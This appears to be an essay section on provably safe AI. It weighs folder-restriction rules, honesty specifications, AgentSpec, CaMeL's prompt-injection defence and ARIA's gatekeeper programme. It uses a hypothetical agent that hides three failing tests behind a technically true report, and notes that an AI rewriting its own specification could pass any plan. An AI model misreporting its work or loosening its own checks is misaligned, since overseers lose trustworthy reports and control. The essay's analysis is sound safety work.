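The agent has four tools, which read, write, move and delete files. The shell refuses to move or delete any file outside the folder. The proof takes one line per tool. Reading changes nothing, writing never removes a path, and moving and deleting remove only paths inside the folder. Refusing leaves the disk unchanged, so the shell always has a safe fallback.

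It helps that the rule is about the disk rather than the delete command, because a rule that only restricted deletions would let the agent move `tax.pdf` into the folder and delete it there.

Validation shows that the postcondition is too weak. If the agent overwrites `tax.pdf` with an empty file, the path still exists and the postcondition holds, but the tax return is gone. To fix this, the specification must also require files′(p) = files(p), and the shell must check where the agent writes and moves files. This change needs no public deliberation, because any user would object to the first version.

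The world model also has a gap, because many operating systems allow one file to have two names. If one name is inside the folder and the other is outside, writing to the first changes the file under the second. A simple map from paths to contents can't represent this, so the team has to model names and contents separately. Paths can also mislead the check. The path `work/../tax.pdf` begins with the folder `work` but leads out of it, so the shell must work out where a path leads before testing it. No other program may change where it leads between the test and the deletion. Engineers can find all of this out because people wrote and documented the file system. If the agent may also run scripts, the check has to move into the operating system, where it covers whatever the scripts do.

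The guarantee covers only the agent's own operations, so an agent that emails a colleague and asks them to delete the file has not broken the rule.

### "Never mislead the user"

The corresponding specification for honesty gets stuck in the same place as the one for the pedestrian detector:

```
SAY (m : Text)
  pre   true
  post  m does not mislead the user
```

Suppose a project has 43 tests. The agent runs 40, leaves out three that it has already found to fail, and reports, "All 40 tests I ran passed." A rule that every sentence must be true wouldn't prevent this, nor would a rule against writing anything the agent believes to be false. The second rule would also require a reliable way to extract a network's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as difficult. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes the same point about genuine photographs,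 which can mislead when shown out of context. Whether a message misleads depends on what the reader already believes, which the text doesn't contain.

A shell can enforce a narrower property, such as displaying the label "tests passed" only when the test program's log shows that all 43 tests ran and passed. But the agent can still write what it likes next to the label, and an agent that could communicate only through labels would lose most of its usefulness. Silence is also unsafe as a fallback, since a user who hears nothing about a failed backup may assume that it worked.

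### Rules on tool calls

Developers have begun to enforce the first kind of rule on real agents. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules in a small language. Each rule names an event, such as a call to a tool, the conditions to check, and the response if they hold, such as stopping the action or asking the user. In the paper's tests, the rules prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and the checks took milliseconds. Specifying the rules was harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules for the robots, they caught about 71 per cent of the risks and missed the rest because the specifications were incomplete.

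*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system designed to protect an agent from instructions that an attacker hides in the emails or web pages it reads. One language model receives only the user's request and turns it into a program of tool calls. Another model, which has no tools, extracts facts from the untrusted text. An interpreter records where each value came from and checks every call against a policy, such as a rule that a document may be sent only to people who can already read it. On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without this protection.

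That is a modest sacrifice for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model spotting the attack. However, the guarantee covers only where data goes and which tools run. A malicious email can still distort the summary of it that the user reads, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, so CaMeL doesn't enforce a rule such as "never mislead the user".

### Objections and replies

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked only that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect code would leave about 80 per cent of that risk.

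Biology shows how far out of reach a complete world model is. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One reader replied that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something much narrower, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A rule against listed sequences resembles the folder rule. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a limit, and Dickson's objection applies to that proposal.

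In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe systems, replied that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. Omohundro's priority is infrastructure that AI can't break into, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak keys. Another commenter accepted that such proofs are feasible but pointed out that they protect only the system they describe. Suppose an AI-written program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every system the program might reach.

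In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather analyse threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is fair, but writing an assumption down helps only if someone can test it. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the shell's model has to cover every plan that could work, while an attacker needs only one, and the AI's knowledge may be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

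Another reply is to give up certainty and ask for numbers. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues reason, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, this is 99.9 per cent for an ε of one in a million, but only 37 per cent for an ε of one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but using it requires a value for ε. Engineers could estimate ε for a warehouse by counting how often the model's predictions fail, but there is no comparable record for an AI that advises millions of people in situations without precedent.

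In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as medicines without them are. The bounds for medicines come from trials on patients, not proofs about the human body, so the comparison supports measured bounds better than proved ones.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect the observations that a proof needs. Mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even with a perfect theory of physics, engineers would have to infer from data whether a molecule is toxic. They propose tamper-proof sensors, which would help with physical measurements, but much of what an agent observes is text written by people who may want to deceive it. A user who receives a proof about an online chatbot also has no direct way to tell whether the proof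 describes the system that is answering.

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but predicted that it would help little with modelling and specification until it was too late. Omohundro relayed a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that level. It is not yet clear whether Dickson's prediction about modelling and specification is right.

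### World models that machines learn or assemble

If people can't write a complete world model, a machine might learn one and keep correcting it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for this, using the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot learns a model of the warehouse while a verifier estimates how much the model can be trusted in each place. If the robot has trained in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut, the learned model may predict that the shortcut is safe even though the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. The verifier should then mark that route as uncertified. Under a related method, the robot adopts a new policy only if that policy is better in every model that fits the data so far.

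Delgrange suggests that a language model write a small world model, as a program, for places the robot has never seen. A model checker then tests this program against the specification. The language model may also revise the specification, for example when a blocked corridor makes part of it impossible. Such revisions would need a safeguard, because refinement can't protect the top-level specification, and an AI that is allowed to rewrite it can make almost any plan pass.

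Delgrange's paper is an agenda and reports no experiments of its own. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why better prediction won't be enough. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility drops during a journey, and under which conditions the safety claim stops holding. Such assumptions and limits usually sit outside current models, where a proof can't use them.

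ARIA's approach is to have people and AI assemble models from parts. It funds 22 theory projects that aim to create a common mathematical language, in which engineers could combine, say, the differential equations of a power grid with a probabilistic model of demand. Ammann wants this language to describe specifications and neural networks too. One kind of specification would limit how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes than if the AI had done nothing. This works better for the folder, where doing nothing is harmless, than for the failed backup.

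### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million to show that general-purpose AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would stand between the AI and tasks such as running energy networks or planning clinical trials. Ammann writes that the demonstrations were supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through such gatekeepers. The applied part of the programme had nine teams in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

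Later that year ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems. According to its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, which events had disproved. A gatekeeper cannot protect against people who run an AI without one. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

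ARIA gives no sign that it found general specifications impossible to write, but because of the change, nobody has tested whether they can be written. ARIA reports no finished gatekeeper for a general-purpose AI on its page. The first-phase projects on physical systems are running to their planned end. In one, on pharmaceutical supply chains, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built models of their processes and is now testing applications with companies. For physical systems, Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller with a proof about the combination, which is the Simplex architecture.

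Most of the new applied funding, £22 million, goes to eight cybersecurity projects that use AI to write proofs about production software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals asked teams to state the attacks and assumptions that each proof covers, and to work in eight-week cycles, with a separate team trying to break into every verified system. These attacks test the specifications in a way that is not available for a specification of "harm". If the attackers get in while the proof still holds, the specification or its assumptions left something out, and nobody needs to debate whether the break-in counts. The programme runs until the end of 2027.
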